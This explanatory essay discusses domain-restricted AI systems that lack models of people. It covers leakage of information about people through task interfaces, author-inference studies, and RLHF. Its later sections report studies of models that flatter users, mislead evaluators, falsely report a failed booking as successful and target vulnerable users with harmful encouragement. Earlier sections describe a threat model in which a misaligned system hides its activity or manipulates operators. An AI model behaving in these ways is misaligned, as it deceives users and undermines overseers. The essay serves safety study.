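# The human interface problem for domain-restricted AI

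## What a domain-restricted AI is, and why people must still communicate with it

A domain-restricted AI is an AI system whose builders deliberately limit its knowledge to one or a few technical fields, such as mathematics or mechanical engineering. Limiting what a system knows is stricter than limiting how it is used. A general chatbot instructed to answer only algebra questions still retains what it learned about advertising, elections and family quarrels, and a well-chosen question may bring it out. A domain-restricted system would never have learned that material, or its builders would have removed it.

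Interest in such systems comes largely from AI safety research, where it centres on human models. A human model is whatever in a system lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. It can be a separate component. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of an accurate machine-learned predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. A human model can also be spread through a neural network that has processed a great deal of human writing. A system is human-blind if it has no human model, or as little of one as its builders can manage, so human-blindness is a matter of degree. A narrow system is not necessarily human-blind, since even an AI restricted to contract law would contain a good deal of information about what people want from each other and how they cheat.

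The main reason to build a system with technical ability but no model of humans is that manipulating people would be harder for it. Suppose an error in its construction led a powerful system to pursue a goal its builders never intended. With a good psychological model, it could infer what mistakes they make and what they overlook, which would make it much easier to hide its activity or talk one of them into giving it access. Kumar and Garrabrant think systems that model people are close in design to systems that manipulate them, so a small error in building the first could produce the second. In their toy example, a bug flips a sign, and a system that accurately represents human preferences works against them. The same bug in a puzzle-solver would be far less harmful. Their other reasons include that people can audit a system's answers more independently if it has no model of their approval,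 and that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer. They do not call any of these reasons decisive.

### Three proposals

The behaviorist genie is an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks set by its user. *Behaviorist genie*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, defines the behaviorist kind as an AI "averted from modeling minds in more detail than some whitelisted class of models". Its builders list the simple models of minds it may use and rule out anything more detailed. The hope is that an AI that understands material objects and technology very well could still do something of great consequence. There are two rough approaches to building one. The system might detect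 when a modelling problem is turning into a problem about minds and divert it to the permitted models, or its designers might use only known algorithms and shape its abilities so that it never gets good at modelling people.

The same page says that the programmers might be a special case, with the AI allowed a more sophisticated model of some of their intentions, though still one too poor for psychological manipulation. It doesn't explain how to draw that line. The exception makes sense because a genie has to take commands, and the page lists interpreting them among the things the restriction makes harder. Yudkowsky later wrote a similar idea into a work of fiction, as part of a list of design principles that a reader reposted as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Under its principle of "domaining", a system designing a molecular manipulator should not be reasoning about its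 operators at the time. The system may apparently have some model of its operators, as long as it doesn't use that model in the engineering.

It is hard in general to keep one subject out of a system's knowledge. Yudkowsky (2015) wrote in *Epistemic exclusion* that nobody had investigated how to do this in a lasting way, and that the obvious difficulty is that most facts are linked to many others. For example, an AI that is very good at predicting everything except the contents of your basement will tend to build something that isn't technically a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. Similarly, a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime would also have to avoid adding up its digits or multiplying 3 by 111. Yudkowsky did allow that a partial exclusion might be good enough in practice.

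Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a second proposal, STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from those fields and inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to make sure that it is not thinking about anything outside its sandbox. Hubinger acknowledges three weaknesses. The best possible STEM AI would probably still have goals at odds with people's, and the hope is only that such goals are easier to prevent in practice when the model does not think about people. A model that stays inside its sandbox might create a second model that does not. And a STEM AI could bring enormous economic benefits, from nanotechnology for instance, without helping to align other AI systems, because that work requires thinking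 about humans. The proposal starts from problems that are already abstract and does not address how to turn a practical need into an abstract problem.

Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant, of MIRI, argued for a line of research more than they proposed a design. They observed that nearly all the practical safety work of the time built human models into its basic setup, and they wanted some that did not. They reasoned that a project should decide early whether to model humans, because it is important to do so very well if it is a good idea and best not to do it at all if it is a bad one. They also suggested that a system without human models might come from training in a computer-generated virtual environment, since an AI that learns there seems much less likely to develop such models than one that learns from human text and video.

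An unsigned commenter on the Arbital page objects to this approach on two grounds. The commenter is shocked by the idea that people would give up so much usefulness for safety. They also find it hard to imagine an AI that one can more or less control until it starts thinking about people, since a fault like that would point to something deeply wrong that will probably cause harm some other way. The second objection is a good one against the idea that human-blindness makes a system safe. It is weaker against the argument from bugs, which assumes that something has gone wrong and concerns how bad the result would be.

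### Where the systems of 2026 stand

The leading AI systems of 2026 are general, and their makers train them on human writing and speech. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists more than a million hours of video, including spoken and instructional material, among the model's training data. Anthropic (2026) states that the web crawlers that gathered data for Claude Opus 5 may encounter most forms of publicly available online data. Anthropic also names public information from the internet as part of the training mix of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as the leader in browsing, professional work and science, and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Developers who want this mathematical skill without a model of humans must build a different kind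 of system or try to remove the model of humans after training.

Removing a model's knowledge of people looks difficult. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes many tools for limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of AI systems, including ways to make text models less knowledgeable about biological hazards, but warns that such methods are not always reliable or competitive. Knowledge of people looks even harder to remove because it runs through almost everything people write, whereas biological hazards are a fairly compact subject.

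The domain-restricted, human-blind system is mostly a proposal. The closest existing systems are narrow scientific models, such as those that predict how a protein folds, which the Singapore document uses as its example of high ability in one domain without generality. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for more of them, for example a model for structural analysis that learns from validated physics simulations and cannot answer questions about anything else. The aim is reliability, since a model that cannot answer outside its field is less likely to give confident wrong answers there, but such a model would also know little about people. Even Yudkowsky, in the article that *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* excerpts, considered one exception to the worldwide halt he wanted on large training runs. The exception covered AIs that solve problems in biology and biotechnology,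 learn nothing from internet text, and stop short of talking or planning. He would have dropped it at once if it complicated matters.

An AI that cannot talk still needs someone to give it work.

### From a wish to a task

A nurse might type, "Please design a hand pump for our village clinic that one person can work all day." A human engineer would know how to handle this ordinary engineering request, even if that meant first asking a few questions. But suppose the request has to go to a solver, the domain-restricted system that does the technical work, whose knowledge covers mechanics and materials but includes nothing about nurses.

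Part of the request is easy to convert. Raising ten litres of water a minute from a depth of twenty metres takes about 33 watts, before losses in the pump, whoever does it. But the nurse didn't specify the flow rate or the depth, and somebody has to supply them because they can't be derived from the laws of mechanics. The same is true of the number of hours in "all day", with or without rests, and the limit that "one person" places on the force at the handle. The right limit depends on whether that person is the nurse, a patient's grandmother or a boy of twelve.

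Kumar and Garrabrant argue that avoiding human models requires a way to turn useful tasks into well-specified tasks that do not depend on humans. Either people must do this alone, or systems that do not model people must do it. When people write an explicit specification by themselves, they usually leave out things they care about, which is one reason AI researchers moved towards vaguer instructions and left the machine to work out what they meant. Automating the conversion looks no easier, because Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how a machine could turn a vague task into a correct specification without modelling humans. For example, the machine would have to recognise that a pump handle three metres high is no use to the clinic, without knowing what people are like.

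A designer could relax the condition and let a second AI that models people do the converting. The solver would still have no human model, but the system as a whole would, and how much safety remains would depend on what passes between the two AIs.

Kumar and Garrabrant raise a wider form of this worry. They ask how someone who has fully solved theorem proving, or manufacturing with atomic precision, gets from there to a better future, given that the solution contains nothing about what would make a future better. The nurse's request is a small version of this problem, since even an excellent solver for mechanical problems can't help the clinic until somebody states its problem in mechanical terms.

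### Where people touch the system

The interface here means everything that passes between people and the solver. People interact with a solver at four points, and a design that closes one may leave the others open.

The most obvious way people communicate with the AI is by setting its task. The solver receives whatever the nurse, or someone acting for the nurse, writes, and both the wording and the choice of problem carry traces of the author. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even very abstract tasks reveal a little about their origin.

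People may also grade designs earlier, while the developers are still training the solver. If engineers mark thousands of trial pumps as good or bad, training adjusts the solver towards whatever earns good marks, and the marks reflect the engineers' tastes as well as the quality of the pumps. A simulator that measures flow and wear could grade the pumps instead. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly suggest that the technical results of several existing safety methods might carry over to a setting without human models if purely algorithmic feedback replaced human feedback.

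When a person reads the answer, information passes from the solver to the person. The solver can produce a drawing with dimensions without any information about the reader, but it seems to need some to write an explanation that a village mechanic can follow. Although reading alone sends nothing back to the solver, if the nurse replies that the explanation was confusing, the solver receives new information about people.

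The last point of contact, choosing among answers, is easy to miss because the person may not write anything. For example, the solver offers eight pumps and the clinic picks the fourth. If the solver, or a later version of it, learns of this choice, it gains information about the clinic's preferences, possibly including some that were not in any specification.

### Formal languages, proof checkers and bits

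Two technical ideas, formal languages and formal specifications, come up in nearly every attempt to narrow these channels. A formal language is a notation with exact rules for which strings of symbols are allowed and what each string means. In arithmetic, for example, "3 + 4 = 7" is a proper statement and "3 + = 7 4" is not, no matter who wrote them. A formal specification states a task in such a language, exactly enough for a machine to decide whether an answer meets it.

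Lean is a formal language for mathematics and also the program that processes it. The claim that the sum of two even integers is even looks like this in Lean:

`theorem even_sum (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n)`

The line names the claim, introduces two integers m and n, assumes that each is even, and, after the last colon, states the conclusion to be proved. The proof is also written in Lean. The core of Lean is a proof checker, a fairly small program that tests each step against fixed logical rules and accepts the proof only if every step passes. A reader can rely on the result without trusting whoever found the proof, or even understanding it. A solver can therefore be given a task and have its work graded without any person judging it. However, the checker does not test whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted. The clinic's pump becomes something like a theorem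 only after someone has described the well, the water and the person at the handle mathematically.

The other idea is a measure of information. You learn one bit from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Three bits identify one of eight equally likely possibilities, so the clinic's choice among eight pumps conveys three bits if the solver had no information about which one they would choose. Leakage, measured in bits, is information about people that reaches the solver through the interface.

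Most clues are less clean than a straight choice, and for these the standard measure is mutual information: how much, on average, seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write X for some fact about people and Y for what the solver receives. Then

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits before the message arrives, H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, and the p's are probabilities. If X and Y are independent, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so Y reveals nothing about X.

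Suppose half of a solver's tasks come from American engineers and half from French ones. If the Americans always wrote in feet and the French always in metres, the unit would completely reveal the author's country, and the mutual information between unit and country would be one bit. If one engineer in ten on each side used the other side's unit, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain and about 0.53 bits would leak. Mutual information measures only what the message makes available, and a solver that has never encountered the concept of a country may be unable to use it. It also counts every bit equally, whether the bit reveals a preference for metres or a weakness that a manipulator could exploit.

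## What a plain-language instruction tells the machine about people

The easiest way to give a solver work would be to write to it in ordinary English, as people already do with chatbots. This would give the solver information about people in two ways. To understand any message, it must already have learned what words mean, what writers take for granted, and what they leave out because any reader would fill it in. Each message then adds information about its writer, such as where they live or how good their English is.

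The previous section measured leakage as mutual information, which covers only what the messages add to what the solver already knows. If the operators sent the same sentence every time, it would leak zero bits, because a message that never varies can't depend on anything. But the solver would still have had to learn English, and a system that learns English from text also learns a lot about the people who wrote it.

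Even a request that doesn't mention people calls for some of this competence. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking for a program that removes duplicates from a list such as 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The wording allows either 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops both copies of the 2. According to Lahiri, human developers choose between such readings through knowledge of the field and conversation, while language models rely on statistical patterns in their training data. Both draw on what people who write such sentences usually mean. Choosing between two equally likely readings takes one bit of information, and a request for a physical object that people will use requires much more.

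### Reading the request for a pump

The nurse asked for a hand pump for a village clinic "that one person can work all day". The nurse means that nearly anybody likely to be at the pump can work it, though a pump that only the strongest man in the district can move would also fit the literal wording. To understand the request, a reader has to infer who will use the pump from its purpose, and know some facts about bodies, such as how far people can reach and how much power they can sustain. A healthy labourer can sustain roughly 75 watts over a working day, but a patient recovering from malaria can't. "One" also leaves open whether the same person pumps all day or people take turns. Anyone who has seen a village pump would expect turns, and would design for many short spells by people of different sizes.

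"All day" probably means the hours when the clinic is open, with breaks, though it may be a loose way to say "without getting worn out". It does not mean 24 hours. The grammar is also ambiguous, in a way most readers would never notice. The endurance could be the person's, in which case the pump needs a light handle, or the pump's, in which case the bearings have to survive many hours of use every day. A human engineer would assume that both requirements apply.

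"Clinic" is probably the word that matters most to the design. Many sick people will touch the handle, so it should be easy to clean. Patients will drink the water, so the parts that touch it shouldn't contain lead. A breakdown is worse at a clinic than on a farm. The phrase "our village clinic" presupposes that the clinic already exists, and suggests that money is short and spare parts are far away. The nurse wrote none of this down. The philosopher Paul Grice explained why such omissions usually do no harm. People in conversation say about as much as the hearer needs, and hearers interpret them on that assumption. If the nurse had added "and please make sure it doesn't poison anyone", a human engineer would have wondered whether an earlier pump had poisoned someone.

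The machine has all of this competence before it reads the request, and most of it concerns people in general. The sentence also contains information about its author. "Our" places the writer in or near the village, and the request for a hand pump suggests that the electricity there is unreliable or absent. The English is fluent and polite. The solver could use the information about electricity, but it also receives the politeness, which it has no use for.

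### The argument from bits

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, answered Kumar and Garrabrant with an argument that a useful system can hardly avoid such knowledge. It starts by counting. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only one of them, or a few. Picking one out of N equally likely behaviours takes

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

because each bit halves the number that remain. Twenty bits will pick one behaviour out of about a million. Shah then observes that these bits are information about what people want, since that is what makes one behaviour right and the others wrong. The system also has to interpret them correctly. So the most useful systems will be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits about what people want. A system that does this well understands people very well, and so it has a human model, though perhaps an implicit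 one that nobody built on purpose. Designers who refuse human models must make do with fewer bits and accept a less useful system.

People must supply the bits that fix the goal, and these can be far fewer than the bits that describe the behaviour. Suppose a pump design consists of forty choices with eight options each. There are 8⁴⁰, or 2¹²⁰, possible designs, so picking one takes 120 bits. But an engineer could state the flow, the depth and the greatest allowable force on the handle, and ask for the cheapest pump that meets all three. Three three-digit numbers come to about 30 bits, and the solver can work out the rest from mechanics and a price list. Go is an extreme case. Its rules fit on a page and define winning exactly, and programs have reached superhuman strength from the rules alone.

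The remaining 30 bits describe what people want only in the sense that they describe what one clinic wants from one pump. A thermostat set to 20 degrees likewise holds a few bits about what a household wants, but it can't use them to predict anything else about the household. A human model is dangerous because it lets a system predict things it was never told, such as which argument would persuade the nurse or which warning an operator would overlook. A limit on handle force presumably gives almost no information about such things.

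Having the correct goal is weak evidence that a machine understands people deeply if the goal is technical and someone has written it out in full. The evidence is much stronger for a goal like "run the clinic the way the village would want", because there is no limit to what the village might care about. It is also strong for almost any goal stated in plain language. Suppose a full description of a satisfactory pump has thirty quantities, each with about a hundred distinguishable values, which makes roughly 200 bits. The nurse's sentence is 82 characters long, and ordinary English carries about one bit per character by Claude Shannon's estimate, so the sentence holds some 80 bits. At least 120 bits have to come from somewhere else. Engineering handbooks could provide some of them. For the rest, the solver has to predict what the nurse would have answered if somebody had asked, and that takes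 a human model. The pump figures are invented, but any short request for a complicated object leaves out information in this way, and it can be short only because the reader already has a model of the writer.

Shah's word "implicit" also needs care, because a solver can hold facts about people without any concept of a person. A solver that learned from drawings of existing pumps would place the handle at about waist height. That height depends on human bodies, but the solver would learn it as a fact about pumps. It could hold thousands of such facts, and restricting its vocabulary would not remove them. Knowing the height of a person's waist would, however, be of little help in deceiving them.

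Shah also describes human modelling as a scale, on which a system's position depends mostly on its task. He cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can do superhuman scientific work without much human modelling. He doubts that the same approach would produce good scientific reasoning in general, because it is so much easier to learn reasoning from people. The argument from bits is best understood as a claim about how much people must specify when a solver has no human model. The solver can do a technical task without one if people specify everything that matters to them, but it must either guess each detail they leave out or get it wrong.

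### What language models infer about authors

How much a message reveals about its author depends on who reads it. Large language models are among the most capable readers tested, so experiments on them show roughly how much information about the author a message contains.

For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gathered 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled the users by hand for eight attributes, including age, income, occupation and place of birth. They then asked nine language models to infer these attributes from the comments alone. The best model was about 85% correct on its first guess and 95% within three guesses. However, the comments came from forums where people were likely to reveal such details, and a guess counted as correct if it matched what a human labeller had concluded from the same user's posts. In one example, a commuter complains of always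 getting stuck "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 infers Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Commercial tools that strip personal details from text did not prevent many of these inferences, because deleting names and addresses leaves local phrases in place.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) later reached similar figures on other data, with 86.7% on SynthPAI, a synthetic benchmark that also has eight attributes, and 84.6% on PANDORA, a collection of Reddit comments. The system is no more accurate than good text-only methods, but it could cite the posts behind more than 98% of its predictions. Anyone guarding an interface could use this evidence to rewrite the few sentences that reveal the most and leave the others as they are.

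These experiments used many posts per person, but a single message can be enough to identify its author. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Kelsey Piper described giving 125 words of her unpublished prose to Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed two other writers. Her test is only an anecdote about one journalist with a lot of published work, but *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) has since reported the experiment on a large scale. Each model was given one text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. The largest collection was 15,136 anonymous reviews written by 3,342 reviewers for a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviewers' identities had never been public, yet Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Picking one reviewer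 out of 3,342 takes nearly 12 bits of information even with a list to choose from. On the collections of recent public writing, the model was right 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of 25% or more.

Success depended on whether the model had seen the author's writing before. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only each author's name and asked how familiar it was with them. It then identified 92% of the stories by authors it had rated as very familiar, and less than 2% of the texts by authors it had rated as completely unfamiliar. This is encouraging for human-blind design, because even if every sentence the nurse writes contains clues to identity, a solver that has never read anything else by the nurse has nothing to match them to.

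Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 named the username behind 79% of comments in a Reddit forum on C++, but only 13% in a forum for questions about anthropology. They suggest that developers may have trained the model on more of the programming forums because such text improves its coding. If so, restricting a model to technical subjects could do little to stop it from identifying people by their writing. A solver that learned engineering from the engineering literature would have been trained on the published work of many of the people likely to send it tasks.

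Demographic traits seem much harder to infer from one ordinary conversation than from many forum posts. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries, who had reported their own age, gender, education and other traits. The researchers asked the model Kimi K2.6 to infer these traits from a single conversation, and it answered for 7,481 conversations. The scores below are micro-averaged F1, which is roughly the percentage of correct answers.

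| Trait | Always guessing the commonest group | Guessing at random | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 58.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Gender | 49.8 | 33.3 | 58.6 |
| Marital status | 59.3 | 25.0 | 58.3 |
| Religion | 59.9 | 25.0 | 58.8 |
| Age | 52.8 | 33.3 | 50.5 |
| Ethnicity | 73.2 | 25.0 | 68.4 |
| Education | 59.7 | 33.3 | 33.0 |

The model did better than always guessing the most common group only for English proficiency and gender. Most of its apparent success came from guessing large groups, such as men, people aged 18 to 34 and native speakers. Those guesses come from its assumptions about who uses chatbots and depend little on the conversation. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of how models infer demographic traits from a question alone, found that such guesses were spread almost evenly across six subject areas on average, with large differences between models. A model that assumes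 its user is a young man gains no information about the user from that assumption, but it does have a crude human model.

The table probably understates what the best current models could do, because Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, one that anybody can download. The only open-weight model that Desai and colleagues tested on naming authors identified 5.4% of the conference reviewers, while Fable 5.2 identified 55%. Still, the contrast with the Reddit studies makes sense, because people who post for years in revealing forums mention their commutes and their children, and someone who asks a chatbot one question may not.

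### Whether the model builds a picture of its user

These experiments asked the models directly about the author. A solver working on a task would not be asked, so it also matters whether a model represents its user's traits without being asked. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such representations in Llama-2-Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Since they had no suitable real conversations with labelled users, they had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or social class. The probes identified the trait correctly in 94% to 98% of cases, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the chatbot has an internal model of its user.

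Those accuracies are weak evidence. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier only on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without any language model, and it identified the traits in 92% to 98% of cases. The role-played users had nearly stated their traits outright, so a probe could succeed simply because the network had kept a record of the wording. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which suggests that it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. Garg notes that these results do not show that the chatbot lacks a user model.

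Chen and colleagues obtained better evidence by altering the network's internal activity directly. For each trait, they wrote thirty questions whose answers might depend on it, pushed the activity towards one kind of user or the other, and had GPT-4 judge which answer suited which user. The judgement matched the push in 93% to 100% of cases. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered direct and connecting flights. After a push towards low social class, it answered that there were no direct flights. Garg's criticism doesn't apply to this result. Llama-2-Chat evidently contains representations of types of people that can change its answers, although the experiment does not establish how often they do so for real users without such a push.

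Cues that match a stereotype make such inferences easier. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) compared stereotyped preferences, such as beer for men, with neutral ones, such as water, and trained probes for age, gender, race and social class. Earlier work had found strong inference from such cues, which Neplenbroek and colleagues contrast with their own results on real conversations. Their probes on two smaller models beat simple guessing, but scored at most around 40 out of 100 with all groups included and around 70 with only two balanced groups.

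The same study found that the topic of a conversation can have much of the effect that a user model would have. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions, such as what salary to ask for, to the end of each conversation. Where the recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged about $360, while individual conversations could shift the figure by up to $20,000. Talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and talk of job hunting lowered it. Younger people talk about job hunting more, so they got slightly lower figures without the model needing to infer their age. The topic therefore carries information about people even when the wording does not.

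### Would a small controlled language be enough?

One response to these problems is to replace ordinary English with a controlled natural language, a restricted version of a human language with a limited vocabulary and strict grammar. Simplified Technical English, which aircraft makers use for maintenance manuals, has about 900 approved general words, nearly all with a single meaning. For instance, "follow" means "come after" and can't be used to mean "obey". Attempto Controlled English, from the University of Zurich, is stricter, and software can translate each of its sentences into logic in exactly one way. In "a customer inserts a card with a code", "with a code" always modifies "inserts". A writer who means that the card has a code must write "a card that has a code".

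The effect on leakage is easier to see if one separates what a message asks for from how its author words it. Write X for some fact about the author, C for the content of the message and W for its wording. Then

$$I(X; C, W) = I(X; C) + I(X; W \mid C)$$

The total leakage is the leakage from the content plus whatever the wording adds once the content is fixed. If a language allowed sixteen equally good ways to phrase the same request, the author's choice among them could leak up to four bits. A language that allowed only one phrasing per request would remove this extra leakage.

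A small vocabulary does not by itself hide who wrote an instruction. A twenty-word sentence could in principle carry up to 312 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and up to 196 bits with a vocabulary of 900. Singling out one person among eight billion takes 33 bits. The protection comes from having few ways to say the same thing, and Simplified Technical English still gives writers a good deal of freedom in what to mention and in what order. It also lets each company add its own technical names, which could be as identifying as a signature.

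Even in a controlled language, the content of an instruction still reveals something about its author. The nearest evidence comes from a study of paraphrasing, in which Desai and colleagues found that having an AI paraphrase a text only partially protects its author's identity, because clues in the content survive. A controlled language would probably remove more of the style than a paraphrase does, but an engineer who always asks about the same unusual valve would still be recognisable.

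Controlled language does more to address the standing competence. Attempto replaces guesswork about grammar with fixed rules, which contain no information about people. Such information could enter through its nouns and verbs. Attempto turns "a person operates the pump" into a logical formula in which "person" is an empty label, and the formula implies nothing about strength or fatigue until somebody adds statements about persons. Each added statement would be a small piece of a human model, but the builders would have written it themselves and could read it, much like the list of permitted models in the Arbital proposal.

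The author can instead leave people out. An engineer who had talked to the nurse might write: "The pump lifts 10 litres of water each minute from a depth of 20 metres. The force on the handle is not more than 100 newtons. The pump operates for 10 hours each day." These sentences mention no person, clinic or village. A solver could act on them with hardly any knowledge of people, because the engineer has already done the interpreting, and has also had to remember the lead. The 100-newton limit is still a fair hint about how strong people are.

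## What training on human judgements teaches a system about its judges

An engineer can write a task that contains almost nothing about people, but if people graded the solver's practice designs during training, the solver has already learned from thousands of their judgements.

### How a grade becomes a training signal

The standard way to train an AI system on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters look at two answers to the same question and mark the better one. People can't rate every answer the system produces in training, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts the raters' choices and gives each answer a score. They then repeatedly adjust the main system to make high-scoring answers more likely.

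Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse both steps mathematically. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to question x. In a widely used version, developers fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring y to another answer y′ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

If raters split evenly between two answers, the scores are equal, and a more lopsided vote means a wider gap. Training then looks for behaviour that scores well without moving too far from the system's starting behaviour, π_base. In the ideal case it ends at

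$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a solver's near-fixed habit without improving its designs. Suppose a solver describes its pumps in two ways, equally often: with a list of their weaknesses, or with a confident summary that leaves the weaknesses out. The raters prefer the confident summary 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41. After training with β at 1, the solver writes the confident summary 60% of the time. This rises to 88% with β at 5 and 98% with β at 10.

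A rater's approval depends both on how good an answer is and on how it looks to that rater. A system that can predict what raters notice and believe can therefore score higher even on problems it can't solve, and training strengthens that ability wherever it appears. The system need not reason about raters explicitly. It could learn that summaries should be confident in the same way it learns that pump handles should be waist-high, as a fact about good designs. But knowing which omissions people miss would be far more useful to a manipulator than knowing the right height for a handle.

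Each human comparison of two answers provides at most one bit of information, and much of that is about the answers rather than the judges. But the reward model can add more, because it is usually a language model itself and may pass on what it learned about people from text.

### Experiments on optimising for approval

The best-known result of such training is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where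 agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is worst when the person who asks the question also grades the answer, because that person may share the misconception. The nurse could easily be such a grader. Someone who believes that a pump at ground level can raise water 20 metres by suction, when the physical limit is about 10, might well prefer a design based on that belief.

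In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout was complete. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

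Sycophantic answers are often easy to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained one model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which outputs came from the trained models. After training, the models were correct about as often as before, but the evaluators approved more of their work and misjudged it more often.

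| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that the evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed.

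These results are weaker evidence than they look. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports from the code that the reward models for the question task were never given the passage. The model being trained was given only the start, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. With a newer model, full passages and some smaller changes, training on the general chatbot ratings raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Chandna and colleagues reran only that setting and did not repeat the human study, so it remains unknown how often the repaired model would have misled people. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

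Although the set-up was faulty, a powerful solver could create a similar situation. The model couldn't find the right answer and the judge couldn't recognise it, so training could improve little except the model's persuasiveness. Engineers grading designs too advanced for them to assess would be in the judge's position, even if the solver could have found a good design.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied feedback from users instead of hired raters. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users reacted badly to news of the failure and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. When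 the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lies stopped, but Llama began to talk users out of the trip.

In a therapy-like setting, only some of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging things like drug use or violence. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background information did not describe them as gullible. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained model showed no difference from the original.

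The experiment also shows a limit of measuring leakage in bits. Knowing which users belong to a group of 2% provides only 0.14 bits per user on average, because for most people the answer is the expected "no". That was enough for the model to pick its targets, though a designer who saw 0.14 bits in a leakage report might reasonably ignore it.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the particular hired rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Anonymous grading would likewise keep a solver from singling out individual graders, but the solver could still learn what most engineers overlook.

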